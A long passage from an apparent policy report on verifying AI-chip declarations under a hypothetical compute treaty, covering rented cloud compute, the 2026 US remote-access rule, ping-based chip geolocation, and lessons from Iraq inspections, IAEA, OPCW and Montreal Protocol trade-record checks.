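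Rented compute is the least certain part. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. The post starts with the roughly 16 million H100e that large American cloud providers own, subtracts what American AI laboratories rent, and asks how much of the rest Chinese companies could be using. The upper limit seems far too high as a best guess, since Google and others need many of those chips for their own products. The post's main conclusion is that nobody outside the cloud companies knows the answer.

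*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US government was still trying to establish how Chinese AI companies rent Nvidia chips overseas. The release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had drawn attention to these rentals.

Megaspeed's dealings with Alibaba suggest why contracts alone might not settle who controls rented chips. Grunewald cites reports that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money, with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. Alibaba was only a customer on paper, but it might have ended up with the business and its chips if Megaspeed had failed to repay the loan. C4ADS (2026) found that Megaspeed has a web of ultimate beneficial owners who may have ties to China.

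Lenders' files could be useful because a lender that accepts servers as collateral will usually want a list of them. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing documents describe Moonshot AI renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, they identify an owner and a user that no foreign seller would have had in its records.

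### The American control on rented computing

The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 should create the first large set of government records on rented AI computing. Besides the licences for five countries, it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide "significant" computing to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China.

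"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, as Morrison Foerster explains. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore provide at most 758 H100s to Chinese companies without the licence. That is about 95 servers, costing roughly $30 million at $40,000 per chip. For B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is 333 chips.

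This threshold is less than 1% of the 100,000 H100e tier boundary in the earlier example, so the licence files should include rentals much smaller than those that would matter individually under a treaty. However, 132 separate data centres with 758 H100s each would together provide slightly more than 100,000 H100e without any of them passing the limit. The rule is meant to prevent this by adding together "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single system. A company would probably need such links to train one large model, but it could answer millions of separate customer requests without them.

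A few features of the rule would make its files especially useful to a treaty body:

- It covers changes of use. If an operator in Johor buys chips for Malaysian customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, it needs a licence then, even though the chips haven't moved.
- It covers existing arrangements. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from the rule's start, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Their applications could provide something like an opening stock of rented computing.
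- It goes by the customer's parent company. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to look for direct or indirect ownership by persons in the embargoed countries.

The files will still have gaps. The supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the intended use, which in American export law includes awareness that such use is highly probable. An operator that misses its deadline faces "future export restrictions", which may not worry one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. An operator that fears punishment for an old contract has a reason to describe it carefully, or to end it before applying.

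The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show to users and can use a lot of computing power. Epoch AI notes that many now run on large transformers, the same type of model that underlies chatbots. An operator could therefore probably switch the chips to other work, so a treaty body would want to count them.

It is also uncertain how long the records will last. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, takes this as a sign that the Commerce Department resisted it to the end. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group thinks American controls are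 more likely to follow a path between robust enforcement and a more transactional approach to China than either one alone. If Washington gave up the rule in a negotiation, no new records would be added unless a treaty required them.

### One data centre, three states

Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Johor with 20,000 H100e and rents all of it to a Chinese AI company. Malaysian companies own and use another 90,000 H100e in Malaysia. The tier boundary is 100,000 H100e.

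| Attribution rule | State that counts the 20,000 H100e | Best record | Malaysia's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Malaysia | Import entries and inspections | 110,000 |
| Owner | United States | The American company's asset register | 90,000 |
| User | China | Rental contract and usage logs | 90,000 |

Malaysia moves into the higher tier only under a location rule. The United States and China have so much computing that 20,000 H100e would hardly change their totals, so the choice of rule matters most to Malaysia, which neither owns nor uses the chips. A location rule would give Malaysia a reason to refuse the data centre or leave it out of its declaration.

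Location is easy to inspect and reflects physical control. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, Malaysia could seize them or cut their power, while the company would lose access as soon as the owner closed its account. The argument for counting chips by user instead is that the Chinese company is training the model.

Like a location rule, an owner rule misses computing that a state rents abroad. It is also harder to check, because companies can transfer ownership to a subsidiary or a joint venture without moving any servers. It would suit a treaty meant mainly to regulate the large cloud companies, most of which are American.

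The user rule must also cover subsidiaries. If the Chinese company rents through a Singapore office, the compute counts towards Singapore's total if the rule goes by the contract, and towards China's if it goes by the parent company. Going by the parent can also produce odd results. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* gives the example of Volvo, which would count as Chinese under such a rule because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it. A Volvo engineer in Gothenburg who used a Swedish data centre would then add to China's total.

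The November rule uses all three approaches. The five-country licence depends on where the chips are going, the exemption for American companies depends on who receives them, and the data-centre licence depends on who will use them. In the Johor example, the American owner wouldn't need the five-country licence, provided its supplier filed the required reports. But new chips for the Chinese tenant would need the data-centre licence, because 20,000 H100e is far above 12 million TPP.

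A treaty could also keep separate entries for location and use:

usable capacity = capacity located in the state − capacity rented to foreigners + capacity rented abroad

Malaysia would then have 110,000 H100e on its territory and 90,000 in usable capacity, while China's usable capacity would rise by 20,000. World totals would stay the same, because each rental abroad is subtracted from one country's usable capacity and added to another's. Inspectors can therefore make a mirror comparison for cloud services, in which the capacity that operators in Malaysia report renting to Chinese companies should match what China reports renting in Malaysia. China would have a reason to report too little, but it would not control the American owner's bills.

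### Keeping a delivery record true

Shipment records go out of date when somebody moves the chips. Location verification would update them by periodically checking where each chip is. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, compared five groups of methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. One of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, said in an interview (Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that a method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only physical inspections and ping-based location verification, a form of geolocation, currently qualify.

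A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which puts a limit on the chip's distance:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most about 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least about 26 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler who delays the reply can only make a chip seem farther away. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for it. The replica servers in the Super Micro case would have failed this test.

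That is precise enough to show that a chip isn't in China, which is what American officials mainly want to know. A treaty that counts chips by state needs greater precision. A radius of 200 kilometres around Singapore includes the data centres of Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia, so the reply couldn't show which of the three countries the chip is in. More servers nearby could narrow the area, but delays in ordinary network equipment would make it hard to tell which side of a strait a chip is on. Inspectors would probably still have to visit data centres near borders.

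The ping-based method is fairly cheap. The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the ping-based method did. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Avellar (2026) agrees that the cost is relatively low, because the method can use security features that chips already have. On-site inspections take so much labour that Avellar recommends them mainly for high-risk exports.

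CSET's researchers reject video for now as not secure enough. Avellar, of IAPS, accepts that someone could stage a video tour or fake it with AI, but would still use either a tour or a visit to follow up when a chip's reply looks wrong. Given the replicas and the "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case, a treaty body would be wise to go straight to the visit if much depended on the answer.

Feldgoise also calls the limits of the ping-based method serious, and Avellar points out that it offers little visibility while chips are being shipped or stored. Chips can't respond to a ping until they are plugged in, and much diversion happens before then. A missing response could mean that a chip is in a warehouse, broken, disconnected or in another country.

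Suppose a state declares 100,000 H100s, and 94,000 of them respond quickly enough to show they are within range. The state then has at least 94,000 of the chips it declared, and inspectors can concentrate on the other 6,000, which responded too slowly or not at all, instead of sampling the whole stock. Until inspectors find those chips, the treaty could keep counting them in the state's total, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does with broken chips whose destruction has not been certified. This check would not reveal chips that the state never declared.

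The treaty body would have to run the trusted servers itself or appoint an operator acceptable to all members, since China is unlikely to trust servers under American control. It would also need Huawei and other Chinese designers to build compatible features into their chips. Without those features, the method would work for most of Malaysia's stock of chips but miss most of the chips Chinese companies have lawfully acquired, going by ChinaTalk's figures.

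A chip in Johor sends the same reply regardless of who rents it. To learn about users, Avellar suggests checking customers' ownership and comparing their stated plans with their known line of business. Avellar adds that cloud providers could make the second check if regulations covered them. But the ownership check only screens customers before a sale, so if a Malaysian customer passed its capacity to a Chinese company six months later, the treaty body would need the provider's logs or the reseller's contract to find out.

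## How other treaties have checked declarations against trade records

Nobody has yet checked a state's declaration of AI chips against trade records, but inspectors have checked declarations of other goods in similar ways. In the 1990s, United Nations inspectors used suppliers' records to show that Iraq's government was lying. Three permanent systems, for nuclear material, chemicals and ozone-depleting gases, routinely compare exporters' reports with importers' reports.

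### Iraq's growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes, and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) checked the declarations. Iraq maintained that its biological work had been a research project with ten staff. Some of the best evidence against this claim was Iraq's import of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. A weapons programme needs tonnes of it, far more than the small amounts hospitals use to diagnose infections.

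UNSCOM (1995) reported in April 1995 that an Iraqi purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988, supposedly for hospitals. By Iraq's own account, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the purchase would have lasted them about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five. It also came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, although diagnostic laboratories normally buy packages of a kilogram or less because the medium spoils quickly once opened.

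Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq claimed that it had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the war, along with the paperwork. By Iraq's account, none had gone to regions without riots. Iraq produced documents to support part of this story but later admitted that it had "recreated" them.

(The totals vary a little. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which summarises a paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, gives 42 tonnes imported before 1991 and 20 tonnes missing. The larger figures may include purchases from other years.)

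The inspectors got their import figures partly by tracing goods back to their suppliers. According to *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), a report by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, they identified one supplier from original packaging found in Iraq, and the supplier told them which types of growth medium it had sold and how much. In December 1994 they also wrote to several governments. According to intelligence experts cited by the news agency JTA, Israel responded with copies of documents on the sale of 10 tons by a British company, Oxoid.

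UNMOVIC reported that some governments would not disclose how they or their companies had assisted Iraq, and that states shared their most sensitive records only once they trusted the inspectors to keep them secret. When a member of the British parliament asked which Western companies had supplied Iraq's biological programme, a minister replied that the government didn't comment in detail on such information (Hansard (1995)).

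#### What the gap achieved

The inspectors confronted Iraq with their conclusions in February 1995, and Iraq denied everything, according to FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a compilation of UN reports. On 1 July, Iraq admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. In August, it acknowledged having filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with them, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995). This admission came after Hussein Kamel, the general who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

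The trade records showed that Iraq's declaration was false, but not what Iraq had done with the growth medium. Economic sanctions added pressure, and Iraq had offered to discuss its biological programme only if it saw progress towards ending them. A treaty body with the same evidence but no sanctions might have got another denial.

Iraq's behaviour between July and August shows the risk of telling a state how much material it has failed to account for. Inspectors strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new figures for bacteria production to account for the missing growth medium. Keeping suppliers' records secret led Iraq to disclose more. Iraq knew that inspectors had some of these records but not which ones, and UNMOVIC found that it often named suppliers the inspectors hadn't known about. A compute treaty body should therefore collect a state's declaration before revealing what chipmakers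 have reported about it.

Inspectors couldn't verify the use, loss or destruction of about 2,160 kilograms of the medium, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group. Before the 2003 invasion, the White House said this was enough to produce 26,000 litres of anthrax. American-led search teams found no biological weapons after the invasion, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks years earlier. The 17-tonne gap had hidden a weapons programme, but the 2-tonne gap apparently reflected only poor records and secret destruction. If 50,000 chips were missing from a state's accounts, inspectors couldn't tell from the number alone whether the state was hiding a programme or had kept poor records and destroyed chips in secret.

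Iraq also tried to shift the burden of proof. In August 1998 it insisted that inspectors either show that it still had banned items or declare that it had complied. The inspectors refused, according to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), because the Security Council had made disclosure Iraq's duty. A compute treaty would need to specify who bears the burden of proof, since a state accused of hiding chips will probably make the same demand.

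#### Paired notices

From 1996, the UN ran a system closer to what a compute treaty might use. Supplier governments notified inspectors of relevant exports to Iraq, and Iraq reported the corresponding imports. Inspectors could then compare the two sets of reports and visit the site where the goods were supposed to be.

The inspectors soon found goods that appeared in neither set of notices. Iraq said it had bought them on the "local market", meaning from private Iraqi traders who had imported them. After the inspectors left in December 1998, supplier governments kept sending notices but Iraq stopped. Over the next four years, it imported at least 380 missile engines through trading companies, despite the Security Council's ban. Comparing notices works when at least one side reports honestly, and these traders had no reason to do so.

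### Nuclear material and equipment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked national accounts of nuclear material for decades. Its calculation is almost the same as the stock identity for chips:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock found

Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, states report imports and exports of nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month of the transfer. The IAEA matches the exporter's entry with the importer's and looks for a "shipper/receiver difference", a gap between the weight the sender reported and the weight the receiver measured.

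The agreement uses a common unit, the effective kilogram, much as a compute treaty might use the H100e. One effective kilogram is a kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium. States normally have to give the IAEA advance notice of transfers above that amount.

It also makes the exporting state responsible for material in transit until the importing state takes over, which happens at the latest when the material arrives. A state isn't responsible merely because a shipment crosses its territory. A similar rule for chips would count a shipment as Malaysia's until another state confirmed receiving it, unless the chips had only passed through Malaysia. Malaysia would then have a good reason to stop smugglers, but its declared total would also include chips it no longer had.

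#### Iran's unreported uranium

In February 2003, Iran acknowledged that it had imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds from China in 1991 without telling the IAEA. Iran argued that it hadn't been obliged to report the material because it came to only 0.13 effective kilograms. The IAEA disagreed, because a state had to include such material in its accounts even if the quantity was too small to require advance notice.

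Inspectors then weighed the remaining material and found that about 1.9 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich, was missing from its cylinders. Iran blamed leaking valves, but in October 2003 it admitted that it had used the material to test centrifuges. A gap of less than 2 kilograms had exposed a false claim of loss. The equivalent under an AI treaty would be a state claiming to have scrapped chips that it was still using.

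The IAEA can ask a state to clarify its reports and can request a special inspection. If the answers aren't good enough, its Board of Governors can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. In Iran's case the Board made that finding in September 2005 and reported Iran the following February, after discovering many other failures. (Intelligence that member states gave the IAEA has caused disputes of its own.)

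#### Reports on equipment

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement covers nuclear material but not most of the machines that process it. After Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol, which more than 140 states have brought into force. Every quarter, these states report exports of listed equipment such as centrifuge parts, including the quantity and where in the receiving country the buyer intends to use it.

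The importer doesn't file a matching report. It has to confirm a delivery only if the IAEA asks, and then within 60 days. This saves a lot of paperwork and lets the IAEA choose which exports to check. The monthly American reports on chips sent to exempt companies in Malaysia and four other countries could work the same way, if Malaysia agreed to confirm deliveries on request.

Export reports miss smuggled goods because smugglers don't declare them. In October 2003, authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A Malaysian factory had made the parts, which had travelled through Dubai. Malaysia had no Additional Protocol in force, so it didn't have to report the export to the IAEA, and the manufacturer said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Even a conscientious government couldn't have reported the parts as centrifuge exports when the factory described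 them as something else.

The protocol's equipment list can also become outdated. It dates from 1997, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group has revised its own list several times since. A list of AI chips by part number would be out of date within a year or two unless the treaty body could add new models without every member ratifying the change.

### Chemical transfers that don't match

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best-documented comparison of exporters' and importers' reports. Its members declare their trade in chemicals that the convention groups into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have few peaceful uses, while industry uses many Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, compares each exporter's annual total for a chemical with the importer's.

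For Schedules 2 and 3, most of the larger transfers don't match:

| Year of trade | Transfers declared | Above the reporting threshold | With discrepancies | Share of those above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% |

The 2019 figures come from the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), and the 2023 figures come from the OPCW (2025). The 2023 discrepancies involved 89 countries. The two figures count as a discrepancy only if they differ by more than the reporting threshold, which is 30 tonnes a year for a Schedule 3 chemical.

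#### Why they don't match

Few of the known causes of discrepancies involve weapons. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists drafting errors among the most frequent causes. One state may report in kilograms and the other in tonnes, or a clerk may read "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half tonnes because some countries use a comma as a decimal point. States also confuse one chemical with another, count the whole weight of a mixture, or record the same December shipment in different years.

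Several other causes would affect chips more directly:

- **Different definitions.** States can choose how concentrated a mixture must be before they count it. In one of the OPCW's examples, an exporter with a 10% limit declares 25.8 tonnes and an importer with a 30% limit declares 21. For chips, an exporter that counted everything above a TPP of 2,000 would declare its H20s, while an importer with a limit of 4,000 would leave them out.
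- **Thresholds for each company.** Some states ask a company to report only if its own trade is above the threshold. In another example, an exporting state declares 1.2 tonnes of a chemical and the importer 2.6 tonnes, because the exporting state never heard about the smaller sellers. Chip resellers could drop out of a national total in the same way.
- **Transit countries and free ports.** An exporter may name a country that the goods only passed through. A government may also not know what has entered its own free trade zone, which is where Malaysian customs found its 102 misdescribed servers.

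The OPCW (2017) reviewed states' explanations for mismatches in 2015 and found that the most common causes were differences in how countries applied the convention's agreed rules. Negotiators can try to reduce such differences by writing clearer rules, but the members had agreed on guidelines for trade declarations in 2008, and roughly 70% of the larger transfers still didn't match fifteen years later.

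#### Letters and replies

The OPCW's staff can write to both governments and ask them to explain a discrepancy. In 2025 they sent discrepancy notes to 44 countries through the organisation's secure computer system, according to the OPCW (2026). A government replies on a form that lists possible causes, and the staff correct the figures where necessary.

A government can choose "not identified" from the menu to confirm that it has checked its data and found no error. If the other government does the same, both declarations stay unchanged and the gap remains. The staff also drop a case once the difference falls below the threshold. In an example from the guidance, an exporter declares 55 tonnes and an importer declares 20. The exporter then discovers that 20 of its tonnes were another chemical. This leaves an unexplained gap of 15 tonnes, which no longer counts as a discrepancy.

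A member state can go further by asking another for clarification or by demanding a challenge inspection at short notice, though no member is known to have demanded one. In practice, the usual response to discrepancies has been training. Officials from 128 countries met in The Hague in November 2024 to discuss how to resolve discrepancies and how customs services could help (OPCW (2025)).

Schedule 1 has a far better record. Members declared 29 transfers of these chemicals for 2023, and both the exporting and importing countries had reported 28 of them. Both governments have to notify the OPCW before each shipment, so they compare paperwork before the goods leave. The small number of transfers also helps. AI servers cross borders in far more than 29 shipments a year, but advance notice from both governments could still work for large orders. For example, if Taiwan and Malaysia both had to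 give notice of any delivery above, say, 1,000 H100e, they would discover most clerical errors before the servers left.

Judging by the chemical figures, a compute treaty would probably start with many false alarms. If 70% of transfers didn't match, inspectors couldn't treat each mismatch as a sign of cheating, and a real diversion could go unnoticed among hundreds of clerical errors.

### Ozone-depleting gases

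The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits gases that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Each country has to keep its consumption below a limit that falls over time. The treaty doesn't measure consumption directly:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Countries report these figures every year to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. Under the formula, an exporter gains by overstating what it shipped, because exports reduce its consumption, and an importer gains by understating what it received. A treaty on computing capacity would create the same incentives, since a state could claim to have exported chips that never left the country.

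Since 1993, the Montreal Protocol hasn't let members deduct exports to non-members from their consumption totals, because non-members have no duty to report what they received. A compute treaty could adopt the same rule, so that a state couldn't lower its total by falsely claiming to have sent chips to a country that inspectors can't visit.

#### Comparing the two sides

Importers' and exporters' figures often disagree here as well. In 2012 the members formally acknowledged that the differences could come from year-end shipments or incomplete data, but also from illegal trade. Exporters already reported where their gases were going, and the members invited importers to report where theirs came from, so that the secretariat could give each exporter a total to compare with its own. They made this voluntary, so a country with something to hide can leave the column blank.

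A 1997 amendment to the Montreal Protocol requires members to license imports and exports of the ozone-depleting gases it controls. Many countries also take part in an informal arrangement that lets an exporting country's licensing officer, before approving a shipment, ask the importing country whether the buyer has permission. This check catches forged import licences and takes little more than an email. Malaysia and Taiwan could do the same with chip permits without waiting for a treaty.

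If a country's figures look wrong, the secretariat asks for an explanation, normally within three months. Other members can also raise concerns. Unresolved cases go to a committee of ten countries, and then to a meeting of all members, which can issue a caution or suspend a country's rights under the treaty. The committee usually asks for a plan to get back within the limits, and poorer countries can receive money to carry it out. Countries have a reason to answer because continued funding can depend on it.

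The protocol also gives countries a reason to inflate their opening figures, because many of its limits are percentages of what a country consumed in a base period. A higher baseline therefore allows more consumption later. A country that wants to revise its baseline must submit evidence, which can include invoices and customs documents from its trading partners. A treaty that froze computing capacity at declared levels would need a similar rule, and chipmakers' invoices would be the natural evidence.

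#### What the reports missed

In 2016, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to limit HFCs, which contribute to global warming and had replaced many ozone-depleting gases. Trade in HFCs was hard to check because international tariff codes didn't separate the main ones until 2022. The EU had started limiting HFCs earlier. *Doors Wide Open* (2019), by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, compared EU customs data for 2018 with the legal quota and reported that imports were about 16% above it.

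The protocol's biggest known reporting failure involved production of a gas called CFC-11. By 2010 countries were reporting almost none, but in 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen by about 25% since 2012. Other researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up enforcement, and emissions fell again.

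Comparing exports with imports could not have found this CFC-11, because producers could make and use it in the same country. Scientists found it because the gas ends up in the atmosphere, where any country can measure it. Chips made and kept inside China would be the hardest to find, because they would not appear in export or import records and AI chips leave no comparable trace. The nearest substitute for an air sample is a data centre's electricity use, which is much easier to confuse with something else.

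### How chips differ from the other goods

| Goods | How inspectors count them | An excuse that is hard to disprove |
|---|---|---|
| Growth medium | Weight | Hospitals used it, or it was lost |
| Nuclear material | Weight and composition | Measurement error, or losses in processing |
| Scheduled chemicals | Weight and concentration | The other country uses different rules |
| Ozone-depleting gases | Weight | It leaked |
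| AI chips | One at a time | They broke and somebody scrapped them |

Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium because an honest count of even 100,000 chips can be exact. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and a 1% error in measuring it would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that the IAEA considers roughly enough for a bomb.

AI chips also have serial numbers, which could eliminate most of the kinds of discrepancies the OPCW encounters. If Taiwan reported exporting a particular chip in December and Malaysia reported importing it in January, a computer could match the two entries despite the change of year. The serial number would also prevent anyone from mistaking the chip for a different model, and it wouldn't matter whether a country used commas or points as decimal separators.

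Iraq's missiles are the best precedent for checking declarations against supplier records. A former supplier gave inspectors the number and serial numbers of the missiles it had sold, which UNMOVIC called critical to the accounts. Inspectors eventually accounted for 817 of 819 imported missiles, a much better result than with growth medium, but they had to dig up and examine wreckage. Iraq had declared that it secretly destroyed 89 missiles, when the true number was 83, to hide that it was making its own engines (UNSCOM). A state could overstate the number of chips it has scrapped for similar reasons, so inspectors should ask to see the remains.

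The small number of chipmakers also helps. Inspectors spent years identifying the more than 200 suppliers that contributed to Iraq's weapons programmes, whereas a compute treaty body could get most of its sales records from a few chip designers and TSMC. After the first sale, though, the people accused of smuggling Nvidia's servers used the same methods as Iraq, including brokers, false end-user certificates and deliveries to neighbouring countries.

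AI servers are far more expensive for their weight than industrial chemicals, so a compute treaty would need much lower thresholds. A 30-tonne threshold makes sense for industrial chemicals, but 30 tonnes of AI servers would be about 230 machines with 1,850 H100s, worth roughly $74 million. Enough servers for 100,000 H100s would weigh about 1,600 tonnes, less than 0.3% of the 569,311 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals that countries traded in 2023. Smugglers could also use ordinary air freight.

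Chips are also easier to resell. Iraq would have struggled to find another buyer for 17 tonnes of growth medium near the end of its guarantee, whereas anyone with a stolen H100 can find a customer within days. Inspectors could also compare Iraq's purchases with what its hospitals needed, because few civilian users want medium in 100-kilogram drums. With chips, that comparison works only in extreme cases, such as the buyer in the Super Micro case, because almost any company could claim to need more computing.

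Remote access lets a state train a model on chips that never enter its territory, and this has no real counterpart in the four older systems. Iraq had to bring growth medium to its fermenters, and Iran had to bring uranium to its centrifuges, so a complete record of imports would have covered what they used. The forms that countries send to the IAEA, the OPCW and the Ozone Secretariat record goods that move or change hands, and none has a column for goods that a state rents in another country.

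## Combining the records to test one declaration

A treaty body testing a compute declaration would combine records much as the inspectors in Iraq did, comparing chipmakers' sales with customs figures and permits. Researchers have published several designs for verifying AI agreements but disagree about how much to rely on such records, especially for chips sold before monitoring began.

### What the published designs would use

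Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten methods and list customs analysis among those that need no access to the suspected state. They say a surge in AI chip imports far beyond what a region's declared facilities need would indicate non-compliance. That seems too strong, since Malaysia's surge in 2025 had several lawful explanations. They also say a state could defeat the method by making chips domestically or using older ones.

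Banks could report large purchases of AI hardware to governments, which would compare the payments with customs entries. This could expose a server declared as "computer components", since the buyer would still have paid the price of an AI server. But the payment could come from a shell company, so the check might reveal the server without identifying its owner.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Owners would register each chip and its location, the registry would be updated with every sale, and inspectors would check a random sample in person. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. But millions of AI chips already exist, and as far as Scher and Thiergart know, nobody has tracked them centrally.

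Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Much of this is meant to show what chips are doing. They point out that a cap on how much computing a state owns needs far less verification, because the verifier only has to collect declarations of ownership and check that they omit no large clusters. A tier boundary based on capacity is the same kind of rule, so a treaty with tiers could do without the hardest technology in their plan.

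They would look for missing clusters by following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. They treat financial audits and suppliers' documents only as supplements because people can forge paperwork, although forgery is riskier when an employee might report it.

Harack and colleagues think that checks a state can make on its own, such as satellite imagery and intelligence, limit how much another state can leave out of a declaration. They doubt that these checks could reliably show what the chips are computing. They also present whether to cover older chips and gaming cards as a political choice. Exempting weaker hardware would make an agreement much easier to carry out, but much AI work would fall outside it, at least at first.

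The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues is the strictest. Monitors would follow each new chip from the factory to its installation in a declared cluster. A factory where monitors couldn't do this would have to stop making AI chips. If the system worked, the treaty body would hardly need customs statistics for new chips, and the older records would matter mainly for chips that already existed when monitoring began.

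| Design | How it would find chips sold before monitoring |
|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | No separate procedure; they list older chips as a way to evade customs analysis |
| Scher and Thiergart | Self-reports, new laws, help from chip companies and intelligence |
| Baker and colleagues | Tracing owners and locations afterwards, which they call a challenge |
| Harack and colleagues | States decide whether the agreement covers them |
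| Scher and colleagues | Several years of sales records, compared with declared clusters |

The draft's plan for older chips is the most detailed. National authorities would collect sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors, then look for buyers that hadn't declared a cluster. International inspectors could check a sample of the sales instead of all of them. Scher and colleagues expect this to help even against a secret government project, since its chips probably passed through a traceable seller at some point. They rate supply-chain records as very useful for international checks on clusters as small as 16 H100s, but expect electricity monitoring to work well only for clusters of about 10,000 or more.

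The treaty text gives each state 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100s, but the accompanying plan allows two years to find the ones with 16 to 100. An honest state would probably miss some small clusters in its first declaration and so breach the treaty.

The designs also differ on whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre without any paperwork. Scher and Thiergart think a search might be effective for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, while the later treaty draft suggests that intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100e. Aaron Scher worked on both. (He is also an author of the report by Harack and colleagues, and Peter Barnett worked on both the treaty draft and the paper by Wasil and colleagues, so where these designs agree, they aren't entirely separate opinions.)

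### A hypothetical state near the boundary

The figures in this example are invented. A state that makes no AI chips declares 400,000 H100e, below the higher tier's boundary of 500,000. All its chips arrived during the years the records cover, so its opening stock is zero.

Customs statistics show $10 billion of net server imports, meaning imports minus exports. An analyst might assume that AI hardware made up 65% to 95% of the value, at $14,000 to $20,000 per H100e. (The servers in the Super Micro case cost about $17,700 per H100e.) The estimate is then:

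stock = net imports × AI share ÷ price per H100e

| AI share | Price per H100e | Implied stock, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | $20,000 | 325,000 |
| 80% | $17,000 | 471,000 |
| 95% | $14,000 | 679,000 |

The range includes both the declared 400,000 and a stock well above the tier boundary, so customs data alone can't show which tier the state is in.

The treaty body next asks for chipmakers' delivery records and the state's export permits:

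| Item | H100e |
|---|---|
| Deliveries that chipmakers recorded | 520,000 |
| Re-exports that permits show | −60,000 |
| Expected stock | 460,000 |
| Declared stock | 400,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 60,000 |

The declaration looks wrong, but it still seems to place the state in the correct tier. Even if the state is hiding all 60,000 unaccounted-for H100e, its total is 460,000, which is below the tier boundary.

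The permits are a bigger worry, because the chips they cover may never have left. There are four simple possibilities:

| | Missing 60,000 scrapped | Missing 60,000 still in the state |
|---|---|---|
| Re-exports left | 400,000 | 460,000 |
| Re-exports never left | 460,000 | 520,000 |

There are 120,000 H100e in doubt. If at least 20,000 of them have left the country or been scrapped, the state's total is no more than 500,000 and it belongs in the lower tier. The treaty body can therefore settle the tier without explaining the whole gap.

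### The record that would settle it

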